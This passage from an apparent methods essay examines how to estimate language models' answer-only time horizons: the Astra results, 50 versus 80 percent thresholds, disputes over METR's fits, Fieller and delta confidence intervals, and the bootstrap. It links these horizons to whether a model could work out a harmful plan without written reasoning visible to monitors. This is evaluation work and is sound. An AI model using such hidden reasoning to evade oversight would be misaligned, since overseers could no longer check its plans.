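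The Astra follow-up also found a large jump. From GPT-5.5 to Astra, scores rose from 1 to 55 percent on ARC-AGI-2, from 63 to 100 percent on a test that requires following a chain of lookups, and only from 25 to 31 percent on Sudoku. The post's rough estimate of Astra's horizon is 15 to 40 minutes, which is 5 to 13 times GPT-5.5's. Astra came about five months after the earlier data end, and the old trend predicted growth by a factor of about 1.3 in that time. Astra's estimated horizon roughly matches the forecast for 2030.

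One possible reason is the recurrent depth that Forkast reports, which would let Astra do more computation before each token than earlier models could. A trend fitted to earlier models would not account for this extra computation.

The standard method gave a horizon of 2.5 hours on the 31 short-answer benchmarks, so the 15 to 40 minutes did not come directly from the fit. Astra scored at least 98 percent on ten of the follow-up's 37 benchmarks, and few questions were long enough to make it fail. The fitted β was 0.28, far below any value Hilton found with METR's data. On a curve this shallow, doubling the length of a task near the horizon lowers the predicted success rate by only about five percentage points, so small changes in the data move the horizon a long way.

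To get a more plausible figure, the follow-up added ten invented benchmarks with human times from 2 to 96 hours and assumed that Astra would fail every question in them. This reduced the horizon to 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. Varying the number and length of the invented benchmarks gave central estimates from 13 minutes to 1.6 hours. Removing the benchmarks where Astra's performance hardly varied, instead of adding invented ones, gave 9 minutes, which is probably too low because it discards the tasks Astra did best on.

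In the comments on the follow-up, a reader objected to the invented failures. The reader said nobody knows that Astra would fail every two-hour task, and that 60 percent success on tasks of two to four hours would not be surprising. The reader thought Astra has no well-defined answer-only horizon, because its success doesn't fall with task length as the curve requires, and that if it had one, it would probably be above eight minutes. The author conceded that the method was "not super principled", but replied that the fit without long tasks was uninformative too, and that it was reasonable to assume some very long tasks exist that Astra can't do without written reasoning. Adding just three invented benchmarks, at 32, 64 and 128 hours, would bring the estimate down to an hour.

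The reader has the stronger argument, because the upper limit of one hour is largely an assumption. Astra would plausibly fail nearly every 96-hour task, but the estimate also depends on the invented failures at two and four hours, where the only real evidence is mixed.

The mathematics horizon is more reliable, because Astra missed 23 percent of the problems from Greenblatt's collection and the curve could be fitted without invented results. The direct fit gave 15 minutes, while the median of the resampled fits was 24 minutes, with an interval of 17 to 41 minutes that excludes the direct fit. Adding 500 counting tokens to the prompt raised Astra's score on these problems by 12 percentage points, so this horizon also depends on whether the evaluator allows filler text.

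## Choosing a 50 or an 80 percent success threshold

Ward and colleagues report a three-minute horizon for GPT-5.5 at a 50 percent success rate. Few people would rely on a model that gets half the questions wrong, so evaluators often report an 80 percent horizon as well. This requires no further testing, because both horizons come from the same fitted curve.

### The horizon at any success rate

In terms of odds, the success curve is p/(1 − p) = (h/t)^β. To find the human time at which the model succeeds at a chosen rate *q*, put *q* in place of *p* and solve for *t*:

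(h/t)^β = q/(1 − q)

h/t = (q/(1 − q))^(1/β)

t = h × (1/q − 1)^(1/β)

At 50 percent, 1/q − 1 equals 1, so the answer is simply *h*. At 80 percent, 1/q − 1 equals 1/4, and the formula becomes

80 percent horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

The 80 percent horizon is shorter than the 50 percent horizon by a factor of 4^(1/β), or 2/β doublings. This factor depends only on β, which sets how steep the curve is. For a model with a three-minute horizon and one with a three-hour horizon, the two thresholds differ by the same factor if the models have the same β.

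In the running example, the 50 percent horizon *h* is 2.83 minutes and β is 1.18. The 80 percent horizon is therefore 0.875 minutes (about 52 seconds), which is shorter by a factor of 3.2. This is consistent with the raw results, in which the model solved 90 percent of the half-minute questions and 75 percent of the one-minute questions.

| β | Slope per doubling | Ratio of the 50 to the 80 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon if the 50 percent horizon is 3 minutes |
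|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 0.19 | 141 | 1.3 seconds |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 16 | 11 seconds |
| 0.71 | 0.49 | 7.0 | 26 seconds |
| 1 | 0.69 | 4 | 45 seconds |
| 1.18 | 0.82 | 3.2 | 56 seconds |
| 1.5 | 1.04 | 2.5 | 71 seconds |
| 2 | 1.39 | 2 | 90 seconds |

The confidence interval of an 80 percent horizon reflects error in the slope β as well as error in *h*. A moderate error in β hardly changes the horizon when the curve is steep, but changes it a great deal when the curve is shallow. For example, lowering β from 1 to 0.5 cuts the 80 percent horizon to a quarter of its length.

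### What METR found at 80 percent

Kwa and colleagues found that the 80 percent horizons of software agents were 4 to 6 times shorter than their 50 percent horizons. By the formula above, this gives a β between about 0.77 and 1. The two horizons grew at almost the same rate, doubling every 204 days at 80 percent and every 207 days at 50 percent. The rates would have been identical if every model had the same slope, but METR fitted a separate slope for each model, so the close match means that the slopes did not tend strongly to rise or fall from older models to newer ones.

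A ratio of 4 is two doublings, so models should take roughly two doubling times to go from 50 to 80 percent success on a task. Using METR's seven-month doubling time, Ord (2025) estimated in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that if a model can do a task half the time today, a model released 14 months later should do it 80 percent of the time. Answer-only horizons doubled about once a year up to GPT-5.5, so the same improvement would take about two years.

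The gap between the 50 and 80 percent time horizons looks wider for later models. Ord gives both of METR's figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, and tdo (2025) gives both for GPT-5 in *tdko's Shortform*. The 80 percent figure for Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, can be calculated from numbers in METR's study of its own modelling choices.

| Model | 50 percent horizon | 80 percent horizon | Ratio |
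|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 3.9 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 hours 59 minutes | about 1 hour 10 minutes | about 10 |

The 50 percent horizon grew by a factor of 12 from the first of these models to the last, while the 80 percent horizon grew by a factor of less than 5. This comparison is rough because METR changed its tasks and its fitting code in between. Much of the widening gap between the two horizons probably also comes from the fit. METR has few tasks long enough to make Opus 4.6 fail, and a few failures on very easy tasks are enough to flatten its curve, which lengthens the 50 percent horizon and shortens the 80 percent one. When METR made all models share one slope, the two horizons for Opus 4.6 were roughly 8.4 and 1.6 hours, a ratio of about 5, which is in line with the 2025 results.

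When METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May 2026, it warned that its tasks can't reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. For a model in that range, the ratio between the 50 and 80 percent horizons would be a poor measure of dependability, because evaluators can't measure the 50 percent horizon properly.

### Why METR stops at 80 percent

Many uses of a model require a success rate above 80 percent. Ord mentions that useful work may require 99 percent or even 99.9999 percent. The formula gives a horizon for any of these rates. In the running example, the 95 percent horizon is 14 seconds and the 99 percent horizon is 3.5 seconds, which is barely enough time for a person to read the question.

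Kwa and colleagues chose not to estimate horizons at 95 percent or above. They explain that this would take a very large set of tasks that covers the whole range of work it is supposed to represent and has almost no scoring errors. METR adds that a 99 percent horizon would need very short tasks, which are harder to design and time, and that a few broken tasks could distort the result.

Scoring errors distort the estimated horizon much more at high success thresholds. Suppose an evaluator has 100 questions of the same length, and the answer key is wrong for three of them. If the model's true success rate is 50 percent, it loses one or two passes and appears to score about 48.5 percent. On a curve as steep as the one in the running example, this shortens the apparent 50 percent horizon by about 5 percent. If the true rate is 95 percent, the model loses nearly three passes and appears to score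 about 92 percent, which shortens the apparent 95 percent horizon by a third.

METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend because the 50 and 80 percent trends are so alike. This is plausible, but the similarity is weaker evidence than it seems. METR reads both horizons off the same fitted curve, so their agreement reflects the fitted slopes and doesn't show whether the curve is accurate at 95 or 99 percent.

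### When the 80 percent horizon is shorter than the timed questions

For software agents with horizons of hours, the 80 percent horizon still falls among tasks that METR has timed with some care. Answer-only horizons are much shorter. Dividing GPT-5.5's 50 percent horizon of three minutes by METR's usual ratio of 4 to 6 gives an 80 percent horizon of 30 to 45 seconds, which falls in the gap between METR's two shortest sets of tasks. If an evaluator has few well-timed questions under a minute, the 80 percent estimate depends mostly on the shape of the curve and on results from longer questions.

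This can make a model look much less dependable after it does well on some very long questions. The 20 extra 64-minute questions raised the running example's 50 percent horizon to about 5 minutes but cut its 80 percent horizon from 52 seconds to about 13, even though the model did no worse on the short questions. The 13-second figure is plainly wrong, because the model solved 90 percent of the half-minute questions.

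The direct fit for GPT-6 Astra is a real example of the same problem. Its 50 percent horizon of 2.5 hours and β of 0.28 imply an 80 percent horizon of about one minute, so Astra would seem far more capable to a reader who saw only the 50 percent horizon than to one who saw only the 80 percent horizon. The curve is shallow mainly because Astra's success depended much more on the type of question than on its length, so neither number is trustworthy.

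Even where the logistic curve fits well, another curve may fit about equally well and give a different 80 percent horizon. Ord proposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task, so its success rate falls exponentially with task length. A model that succeeds on 80 percent of one-minute tasks would then succeed on 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51 percent, of three-minute tasks. With this curve, the 80 percent horizon is always ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 0.322, times the 50 percent horizon. Ord found that the curve fitted METR's data about as well as the logistic one, although it has one adjustable number instead of two.

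Fitted to the running example, Ord's curve gives a 50 percent horizon of 3.5 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 68 seconds, while the logistic curve gives an 80 percent horizon of 52 seconds. The log-likelihood is −63.8 for Ord's curve and −62.5 for the logistic curve, which has one more parameter. The difference is too small to strongly favor either curve, so with 120 questions, the choice of curve alone leaves the 80 percent horizon uncertain by about a third, before accounting for sampling error.

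In METR's tests on Opus 4.6, the 80 percent horizon also varied more than the 50 percent horizon across the curves that METR considered reasonable, by a factor of about 2 compared with about 1.5.

### Typical tasks and average tasks

An 80 percent horizon of one minute could mean that the model has an 80 percent chance of passing a one-minute task of average difficulty for its length. It could also mean that the model has an 80 percent chance of passing a one-minute task picked at random. These definitions can give quite different horizons because tasks of the same length vary so much in difficulty.

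Suppose a third of the one-minute tasks are typical, a third are easier and a third are harder. The model's odds of success are 4 to 1 on the typical tasks (80 percent), five times higher on the easier ones (95 percent) and five times lower on the harder ones (44 percent), so its average success rate is 73 percent. The harder tasks lower the average more than the easier ones raise it, because a rate of 80 percent can rise by only 20 points. If β is 1, tasks would have to be about 1.6 times shorter for the average to reach 80 percent. The effect disappears when the success rate on typical tasks is 50 percent, because the three rates are then 83, 50 and 17 percent, which average 50.

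Moss (2026), in *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, argued that METR had overlooked this effect and that its 80 percent horizons were therefore roughly ten times too long. Moss fitted a model from item response theory in which a task's difficulty depends on how long it takes humans, plus a random amount specific to that task. The random part was large enough that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard for the AI models as an average task 4.7 times longer.

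For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this analysis gave an 80 percent horizon of 21 minutes on typical tasks but only 0.8 minutes on randomly chosen ones. Moss interpreted METR's published figure of about 15 minutes as describing typical tasks, and argued that predicting success on a random task requires the average over all tasks. The correction had a modest effect on forecasts because it lowers every model's horizon without changing the growth rate.

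Thomas Kwa, the first-listed author of METR's 2025 paper, replied in the comments that METR's method comes closer to the average than to the typical task. METR fits its curve to the results of every task and never computes an average difficulty for each length, so differences between tasks of the same length make the curve shallower. A statistician who works with METR agreed that the average is the right target and that the plain logistic fit should come close to it. The statistician's own model, which also allows difficulty to vary, gave 80 percent horizons for recent models about twice as long as METR's.

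The statistician suggested that errors in METR's human times might explain Moss's very short horizons. Some of these times are measurements, while others are estimates that can be far off. Moss used one figure for the spread in difficulty across all tasks, so a bad estimate of a task's length would count as unusual difficulty. Moss had already warned that treating the human times as exact could affect the horizons, and expected a smaller gap if the analysis allowed for errors in them.

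Moss then conceded that it was wrong to say METR's approach measures success on typical tasks, but maintained that it doesn't clearly measure the average either. An updated version of the post added newer data and more plots, but its summary still includes the claim that the 80 percent horizons are too long by an order of magnitude.

METR's later tests are strong evidence against that claim. One method averaged the pass rates of all tasks within a factor of two in length, which is close to directly measuring success on randomly chosen tasks. If the logistic curve overstated the 80 percent horizon tenfold, this method should have given a far shorter one. But all of METR's methods gave results for Opus 4.6 within about a factor of two of each other, and the alternatives mostly gave longer 80 percent horizons than the standard fit.

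Nguyen and Fithian provide a second check. They define the horizon at any success rate as an average over all tasks of a given length. As Moss recommends, one of their models gives each task its own random difficulty and then averages over it. For the strongest AI models, the resulting success curves nearly coincide with the plain logistic ones, so averaging over difficulty does not by itself produce a tenfold gap.

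Moss's distinction was right, but he put METR's numbers on the wrong side of it. There is less reason for confidence about answer-only horizons, though, because Nguyen and Fithian's curves departed most from the logistic ones for models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, the range of recent answer-only horizons. On task families left out of the fit, both of their models' predictions around the 80 percent level scored better than a logistic curve's.

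Answer-only questions also vary widely in type. Suppose a quarter of the 30-second questions in a collection were as hard for GPT-5.5 as the KenKen puzzles, of which it solved 3 percent. Even with perfect scores on the rest, it would average only 76 percent at that length. If the mix were the same at every shorter length, the model would not average 80 percent at any length. The logistic curve would still give an 80 percent horizon, because it always rises toward 100 percent as questions get shorter.

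### What a model can sometimes do and what it does dependably

The 50 percent horizon is better for comparing models or following a trend. Ord notes that METR chose it as the easiest level to estimate robustly. This horizon doesn't depend directly on the curve's slope, and an evaluator can usually find questions both shorter and longer than it.

The 50 percent threshold also suits questions about what a model might be capable of. Kwa and colleagues could not rule out that an AI able to do month-long tasks would transform society, possibly with catastrophic results, even if it succeeded only half the time. Someone who wants to know whether a model could ever work out a harmful plan without writing it down should also care about occasional success. If the model can try repeatedly and failed attempts have few consequences for it, even a 20 percent horizon may be relevant. In the running example,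 the 20 percent horizon is 9.1 minutes, which is as far above the 50 percent horizon on a logarithmic scale as the 80 percent horizon is below it.

A plan that depends on several unwritten steps in a row needs each step to be much more reliable. If each of five independent steps succeeds half the time, the whole plan works about 3 percent of the time. At 80 percent per step, it works about 33 percent of the time. The 80 percent horizon is therefore more informative for a model that must get every step right without being able to check its work, though even that horizon may overstate what the model can do.

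At the 80 percent horizon, a model's chance of success can still vary widely between questions. Because repeated runs mostly agree, the model might nearly always solve four fifths of the questions at that length and hardly ever solve the rest. Asking again would then seldom help, and the model would be of little use to someone whose work consisted of the hard fifth. For that user, the success rate on that kind of question matters more than either horizon.

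An evaluator who wants to report dependability should give an 80 percent horizon only if there are accurately timed questions both shorter and longer than that horizon. Otherwise, the raw success rates on the shortest questions are safer to report because they don't depend on a fitted curve.

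## Confidence intervals for horizons of a few minutes

The running example's 50 percent horizon of 2.83 minutes would have been somewhat different if the evaluator had used another 120 questions of the same kind. A 95 percent *confidence interval* is a range around the estimate, and a sound method produces ranges that contain the true value in 95 percent of repeated studies.

For the running example, the approximate interval is 1.96 to 4.08 minutes for the 50 percent horizon and 0.50 to 1.53 minutes for the 80 percent horizon. The example's invented questions are independent of each other and have exact human times. Real benchmarks have neither property, which is why GPT-5.5's interval runs from 0.84 to 62 minutes even though it is based on thousands of questions.

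### Intervals as factors

The interval from 1.96 to 4.08 minutes is symmetric around 2.83 on the logarithmic scale, because its limits are 2.83 divided by 1.44 and 2.83 multiplied by 1.44. In minutes, the upper limit is farther from 2.83 than the lower limit is. The 80 percent horizon is uncertain by a factor of 1.75 in either direction.

When the uncertainty is large, a confidence interval calculated in plain minutes can include impossible negative times. If a three-minute horizon is uncertain by a factor of four, it lies between 45 seconds and 12 minutes. For the same uncertainty, the usual approximation in minutes gives three minutes plus or minus 4.2, so the interval starts at about −1.2 minutes.

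GPT-5.5's confidence interval is asymmetric even on a log scale. Its lower limit is the three-minute estimate divided by 3.6, and its upper limit is about 21 times the estimate, so the data are stronger evidence against a much shorter horizon than against a much longer one.

### The delta method

Toxicologists have long faced the same problem with the median lethal dose, the dose that kills half the animals in a test. *Fiducial Generalized Confidence Interval for Median Lethal Dose (LD50)* (E, Hannig and Iyer, 2009) compares several intervals for this dose, all based on a logistic curve over the logarithm of the dose. For language models, human time corresponds to the dose, and a failed question corresponds to a dead animal. The simplest of these intervals comes from the *delta method*.

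Let *u* be the number of doublings between a task's human time and 2.83 minutes, so that a four-minute task has a *u* of 0.5 and a one-minute task has a *u* of −1.5. The success curve is then a straight line:

log-odds of success = a − b × u

In the running example, *a* is 0 and *b*, the slope per doubling, is 0.82. The standard error, which is the typical size of the estimation error, is 0.22 for *a* and 0.15 for *b*. These two errors are uncorrelated here because the questions lie symmetrically around 2.83 minutes. The horizon at success rate *q* is the point where the line reaches L = ln(q/(1 − q)):

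u = (a − L)/b

This is a ratio of two uncertain numbers. The delta method replaces it with a straight-line approximation close to the estimates, which gives

SE(u) ≈ √(SE(a)² + u² × SE(b)²) / b

At 50 percent, *u* is 0, so the slope's error has no effect. The standard error is 0.22/0.82, or 0.27 doublings. A 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, which is 0.53 doublings, or a factor of 1.44.

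At 80 percent success, *u* is −1.69, and the slope's error contributes more than half of the variance. An error in the slope tilts the line around the middle of the data, so it moves the line more at points farther from the middle. The standard error rises to 0.41 doublings and the factor to 1.75.

The 50 percent horizon is unaffected by the slope's error only because it lies exactly in the middle of the question lengths. GPT-6 Astra's 50 percent horizon is near or beyond the length of the longest questions in its benchmarks, so the slope's error affects it too.

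### Fieller's method

The delta method works well when the slope is large compared with its error. It approximates the horizon with a straight line, which is a poor approximation when the slope could be close to zero, because calculating the horizon involves dividing by the slope. E. C. Fieller developed a method that avoids this problem in the 1940s and 1950s. *A Geometric Approach to Confidence Sets for Ratios* (von Luxburg and Franz, 2007) restates his method and proves it with a simple picture.

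Fieller's method tests every possible horizon in turn. If the true horizon is at some point u₀, then a − L − b × u₀ should differ from zero only by chance. This quantity involves no division, so its standard error is easy to calculate. The interval contains every u₀ that passes the test:

|a − L − b × u₀| ≤ 1.96 × √(SE(a)² + u₀² × SE(b)²)

For the running example, this gives an interval of 1.91 to 4.18 minutes for the 50 percent horizon, almost the same as the delta method. For the 80 percent horizon, it gives 0.39 to 1.37 minutes, with the lower end a factor of 2.2 below the estimate and the upper end a factor of 1.6 above it. The interval is lopsided because a shallower slope moves the 80 percent horizon farther than a steeper one does. The estimated 80 percent horizon is 1.7 doublings below the 50 percent horizon. It would be 2.7 doublings below with a slope of 0.52 per doubling, and 1.2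 doublings below with a slope of 1.12.

The difference between the delta method's interval and Fieller's depends largely on *g*, the square of 1.96 × SE(b)/b, which is 0.13 in the running example. Fieller's interval becomes very lopsided as *g* approaches 1. In a study of sedation, *Effective doses of propofol and oliceridine fumarate for painless hysteroscopy*, *g* was 0.884. For the dose of propofol that works in 95 percent of patients, the delta method gave an interval of 1.84 to 2.61 milligrams per kilogram of body weight, while Fieller's method gave 2.02 to 8.31.

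When *g* exceeds 1, the data are compatible with a slope of zero, and Fieller's interval has no limit on at least one side. Suppose the evaluator in the running example had used only the two- and four-minute questions, of which the model solved 12 and 8 out of 20. The fitted 50 percent horizon is still 2.83 minutes, and the delta method gives a reasonable-looking interval of 1.6 to 4.9 minutes. Fieller's interval includes every possible horizon, because with 40 questions a gap of 12 to 8 could easily be due to chance, and a model that solves half the questions at every length has no particular horizon.

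For the 80 percent horizon, the same 40 questions exclude only values between 1.9 and 22 minutes. Values above 22 minutes belong to curves on which success rises with task length. An evaluator who assumes that success does not rise with task length can say that the 80 percent horizon is below 1.9 minutes.

Von Luxburg and Franz plot the two estimates as a point, with the denominator on the horizontal axis, so the ratio is the slope of the line from the origin through that point. An ellipse around the point represents the uncertainty, and the interval contains the slopes of all lines from the origin that touch the ellipse. If the ellipse reaches the vertical axis, one of those lines is vertical and the ratio can be infinite. If the ellipse covers the origin, every line from the origin touches it, so the interval contains every possible ratio.

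### Whether an interval should always have limits

*Ratios* (Franz, 2007) explains Gleser and Hwang's theorem that any method that always gives finite limits for a ratio can miss the true value far more often than it should. Reporting a ratio only when its interval is finite has the same defect. Many researchers still dislike an interval without limits. The propofol study reported the delta method's interval, partly for the weak reason that Fieller's upper limit was far above any dose a doctor would use. For pass-or-fail data, *On the Accuracy of Fieller Intervals for Binary Response Data* (Sitter and Wu, 1993) found Fieller's intervals generally better than the usual approximation.

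Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) propose a compromise in *Penalized Fieller's Confidence Interval for the Ratio of Bivariate Normal Means*. Their method moves the estimated denominator away from zero just enough to keep the interval finite. In their simulations, the interval contained the true value about as often as it should, even where Fieller's original method gave infinite intervals 40 percent of the time.

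The compromise assumes that the denominator isn't zero. This assumption is safe for a poison, since a large enough dose will kill more animals than a small one. It is less safe for answer-only responses, because a model's success may depend mostly on the type of question and hardly at all on how long the question takes a human. In that case an interval without an upper limit is the correct result, and the evaluator needs questions with a wider range of human times.

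### The hierarchical bootstrap

Both formulas need standard errors, and the simple ones are valid only if all the questions are independent. Most horizon studies instead use the *bootstrap*, which Efron introduced in 1979. The evaluator treats the data as if it were the full population, draws new data sets from it at random, and repeats the fit on each one. The spread of the results shows how much the estimated horizon is likely to vary from sample to sample.

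A *hierarchical bootstrap* does this in stages, so that related results stay together. Kwa and colleagues used three levels, and the procedure, as METR (2026) describes it for the current suite of about 80 task families, runs as follows:

1. Draw 80 families at random from the 80, putting each one back after drawing it. Some families come up two or three times, and about 37 percent don't come up at all.
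2. In each chosen family, draw as many tasks as it contains, again with replacement.
3. For each chosen task, draw as many runs as the model made, usually eight, from the recorded runs.
4. Recompute the weights for the new data set, fit the success curve and record the horizon.
5. Repeat all of this, 10,000 times in Kwa and colleagues' case, and sort the horizons. The middle 95 percent of them form the interval.

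Ward and colleagues drew benchmarks first, then questions within each benchmark, then runs of each question, and repeated this 10,000 times. In every resample they added random errors to the human times. METR's intervals don't account for these errors, so the two sets of intervals don't cover the same uncertainties.

Resampling at the top level, that of benchmarks, usually affects the interval most. A resample of the 32 benchmarks used for GPT-5.5 leaves out about 12 of them and counts others several times. About one resample in eight includes neither of the two related versions of SHADE-Arena, which supply the longest questions. Other resamples include them a total of four or five times. These resamples probably account for much of the gap between the three-minute estimate and the 62-minute upper limit.

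### Why thousands of questions hold so little information

The 31 short-answer benchmarks in *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* contain about 26,400 questions, but the questions aren't independent. For example, a model that can't solve one KenKen puzzle usually can't solve the next one either. A model's average score is therefore less certain than it would be with the same number of independent questions, which would determine it to within a fraction of a percentage point.

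Statisticians measure this with the *design effect*, the factor by which grouping multiplies the variance of an average. For groups of *n* questions whose results have a correlation of ρ within a group, it is

1 + (n − 1) × ρ

Even a tiny correlation within groups can substantially increase the standard error when the groups are large. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* gives an example with 1,000 observations per group and a correlation of 0.01, where the standard error is 3.3 times what it would be if the observations were independent.

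The correlation within answer-only benchmarks is much higher than 0.01. GPT-5.5's scores on the 31 benchmarks range from 1 to 100 percent, with a standard deviation of about 32 points, so differences between benchmarks make up about 40 percent of the variation in its results. If the benchmarks are a random sample of what one could test, the average score has a standard error of nearly 6 points, about the same as from 70 independent questions. Human time explains some of the differences between benchmarks, so the data constrain the fitted curve slightly more than 70 independent questions would. Adding ten new benchmarks would narrow the confidence interval, but adding 10,000 questions to the existing ones would hardly change it.

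Many evaluators ignore this kind of dependence. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that the standard errors in typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60 percent too small. If a standard error is 50 percent too small, the correct interval is twice as wide as the published one.

If the 120 questions in the running example came in 12 families of ten, with a correlation of 0.3 within each family, the design effect would be 3.7. The fitted curve would be the same, but the interval for the 50 percent horizon would widen from 1.96–4.08 minutes to roughly 1.4–5.7 minutes.

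### More runs or more tasks

Repeated runs of one task are even more alike than different tasks in one family. Nguyen and Fithian found that 83 percent of METR's run sets were unanimous, meaning the runs all succeeded or all failed. About 60 percent would be unanimous if runs were independent. Redrawing runs from a unanimous set always gives the same result, so the third level of METR's bootstrap, which redraws runs, changes nothing for most tasks. Nguyen and Fithian's model includes a correlation between runs, which gives less weight to tasks with many runs because those runs "carry redundant information".

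Running each task more than once adds little precision. Suppose that, much like GPT-5 near its horizon, a model always passes a third of the tasks, always fails a third, and passes each of the rest half the time. The variance of the average score is then 0.25 divided by the number of tasks with one run per task, 0.177 divided by the number of tasks with eight runs, and 0.167 divided by the number of tasks with unlimited runs.

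If the running example followed this pattern, running all 120 questions eight times would take 960 runs and be as informative as running 169 questions once. No number of repeats would be more informative than running 180 questions once. Extra runs average out the randomness in the model's answers, but they can't show how the model would do on questions the evaluator didn't choose.

This makes it fairly harmless that the Astra follow-up ran each question only once, while Ward and colleagues used eight runs. The author reports almost no variation in Astra's answers.

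New tasks can narrow a confidence interval, as METR found with Claude Opus 4.5. When METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks, the upper limit of the model's interval fell from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimated horizon. On a logarithmic scale, the distance from the estimate to the upper limit shrank by more than 40 percent, while a third more tasks would normally shrink it by about 14 percent. The difference is probably due to the length of the added tasks, since the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. For a three-minute horizon, the equivalent would be to add new kinds of questions that take a person between about 20 seconds and half an hour.

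All these intervals get part of their precision from the logistic curve, which uses results on tasks much shorter or longer than the horizon to help locate it. A commenter on *How to game the METR plot* instead took a fine grid of task lengths, estimated the success rate at each from nearby tasks only, and kept every length at which a 50 percent success rate was consistent with the data. This is the same idea as Fieller's method, but without the logistic curve. The intervals were a bit wider, and the overall trend was similar.

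### Resamples without a sensible fit

Some resamples produce a curve with no usable horizon. With only the two- and four-minute questions of the running example, about one resample in eight would show success that stays level or rises with task length. A rising curve also crosses 50 percent somewhere, and software could record that crossing as an ordinary horizon, so the evaluator has to check the sign of the slope in every resample.

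The opposite failure occurs when a model passes every task up to some length and fails every longer one, which makes the best-fitting slope infinite. E and colleagues found a closely related problem in simulated experiments with six doses and six animals per dose, where 260 of 1,000 data sets had too few mixed results for a finite fit. This failure matters little for estimating a time horizon, because the horizon must lie between the longest passed task and the shortest failed one, and the evaluator can record the midpoint.

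Flat success curves are harder to handle. For Astra, the follow-up discarded every resample in which success rates hardly differed between questions. It kept a resample only if the success rate, corrected for guessing, was at least 0.3 higher for the question at the 90th percentile of success than for the one at the 10th. This removed 664 of the 10,000 resamples.

Discarding resamples whose fitted curves are level makes the interval too narrow, for the same reason that reporting only finite intervals does. The curves are level because Astra got nearly everything right, so these resamples are evidence for a very long horizon. It is better to keep them and count their horizons as having no upper limit. If they make up more than 2.5 percent of all resamples, the 95 percent interval should have no upper limit.

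Counting discarded resamples as unlimited would have changed little for Astra's short-answer benchmarks, because the upper limit was already far beyond the longest question. When the follow-up added benchmarks with longer answers, it discarded 214 resamples and reported an upper limit of 1,157 hours. Counting those 214 as unlimited would have moved the limit from the 97.5th to the 99.6th percentile of the remaining resamples. Neither figure should be taken literally, and reporting both as "no upper limit" would have been clearer.

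The lower limit of about 13 minutes on the short-answer benchmarks is more useful. Astra's 80 percent horizon also has both a lower limit, 5 seconds, and an upper limit, 5.5 minutes, because the benchmarks contain many questions in that range.

### Errors that models share

If a benchmark's three-minute questions are unusually easy, every model tested on them gets a horizon estimate that is too long. Kwa and colleagues report that the errors in different models' horizons are highly correlated for this reason. The models also tend to pass the same tasks, with an average correlation of about 0.73, partly because they all do better on short tasks.

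Errors shared by two models' horizon estimates partly cancel when the horizons are compared. Suppose each horizon is uncertain by a factor of two. If the errors were independent, the ratio of the horizons would be uncertain by a factor of 2.7. With a correlation of 0.8 between the errors, that falls to about 1.5. METR is more cautious in its note on the limits of its method, where it says that error bars for comparisons are only "a bit smaller" than those for single models.

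To benefit from this, an evaluator must use the same resampled tasks for both models and compute the ratio in each resample. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing models question by question for the same reason, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that such paired comparisons can detect differences several times smaller than unpaired ones can. The Astra follow-up used a paired comparison in its test of filler text, so the 12-point gain from 500 counting tokens in competition mathematics has an interval of 10.0 to 14.6 points. Two separate samples of the same size would have given an interval about 50% wider.

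An error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling time unchanged. This is why Kwa and colleagues could estimate their doubling time to within about 19 percent even though single horizons were uncertain by a factor of about two. In Ward and colleagues' study, the upper limit for GPT-5.5's horizon is 74 times the lower limit, while the upper limit for the doubling time is about four times the lower limit. A forecast of when models will reach a horizon of 30 minutes still depends on the horizons themselves. If the doubling time is about a year, an error of a factor of two in every horizon moves the forecast date by about a year.

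Errors that affect some models' horizons more than others' change the trend across models. The weakest models' horizons depend mainly on questions that take people a few seconds, and the strongest models' on questions that take minutes or hours, so a timing error at only one end of the scale has this effect. In its note, METR raises this concern about its own long tasks, most of which have no measured human times.

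The answer-only format could introduce another such error. If it handicaps models trained to reason at length, it lowers the horizons of recent models but not those of GPT-2 or GPT-3, and progress looks slower than it was. The comparison between GPT-5.5 and Astra has a related problem, because Astra received a different system prompt that helped elicit immediate answers. The author doubts that this harmed the analysis, but resampling the questions can't show how much of Astra's gain came from the prompt.

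## Fits with few tasks shorter than the horizon

A logistic curve crosses 50 percent at some task length, the estimated horizon, even if every question in the test is longer than that. The evaluator then has to extrapolate below the shortest question, where errors in the slope matter most. If the test has questions on both sides of the horizon, the evaluator can interpolate between observed results instead. When a test of answer-only responses lacks questions on one side, it is usually the short side.

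### The running example without its short questions

Suppose the evaluator in the running example had only the 60 questions of 4, 8 and 16 minutes. The model solved 8, 5 and 2 of the 20 questions at these lengths, respectively. The fitted 50 percent horizon is then 3.0 minutes and β is 1.24, compared with 2.83 minutes and 1.18 for all 120 questions. The short questions seem hardly necessary if we look only at these estimates.

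Fieller's method, which allows for a slope close to zero, gives a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.005 seconds to 5.1 minutes. The upper limit is useful because the model failed most of the questions at all three lengths. The lower limit is implausibly low because these 60 results can't rule out a nearly flat curve, which would reach 50 percent only for questions too short to read. The delta method gives an interval of 1.2 to 7.2 minutes, which again doesn't reflect this uncertainty.

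The 80 percent horizon is 0.98 minutes, about a quarter of the length of the shortest question. Its Fieller interval runs from about a billionth of a second to 2.6 minutes, so the evaluator can only say that the horizon is below 2.6 minutes.

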